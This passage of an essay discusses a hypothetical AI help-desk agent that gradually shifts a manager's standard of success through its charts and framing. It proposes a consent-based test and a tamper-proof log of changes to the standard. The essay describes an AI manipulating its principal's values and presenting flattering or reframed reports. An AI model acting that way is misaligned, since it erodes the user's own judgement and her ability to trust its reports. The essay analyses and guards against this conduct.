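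A better way to tell the two apart is to ask whether she would have agreed on Monday to that kind of influence. Asking her on Friday whether she is happy with the change won't work, because she will answer by the standard she now holds. On Monday she would surely have agreed to hear about clients who might leave, but probably not to see a chart designed to make her care less about customers. The test is imperfect, because people sometimes refuse advice that they later have good reason to be grateful for. A manager who dreads complaints, for example, might have asked on Monday not to hear any.

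A client can also limit a human adviser's influence by asking a second one, who was trained elsewhere and may disagree, but a second copy of the same AI model will probably favour the same interpretation as the first. If thousands of managers use that model, they may all gradually adopt the same idea of what "under control" means without discussing it.

The help desk could at least make such changes visible. The agent could store the manager's original standard somewhere it can't edit, record each later change along with who proposed it and why, and show both alongside Friday's result. If the standard had changed from "every problem solved" to "most" on Wednesday, she could see whether she had been reading tickets that day or only the agent's charts.
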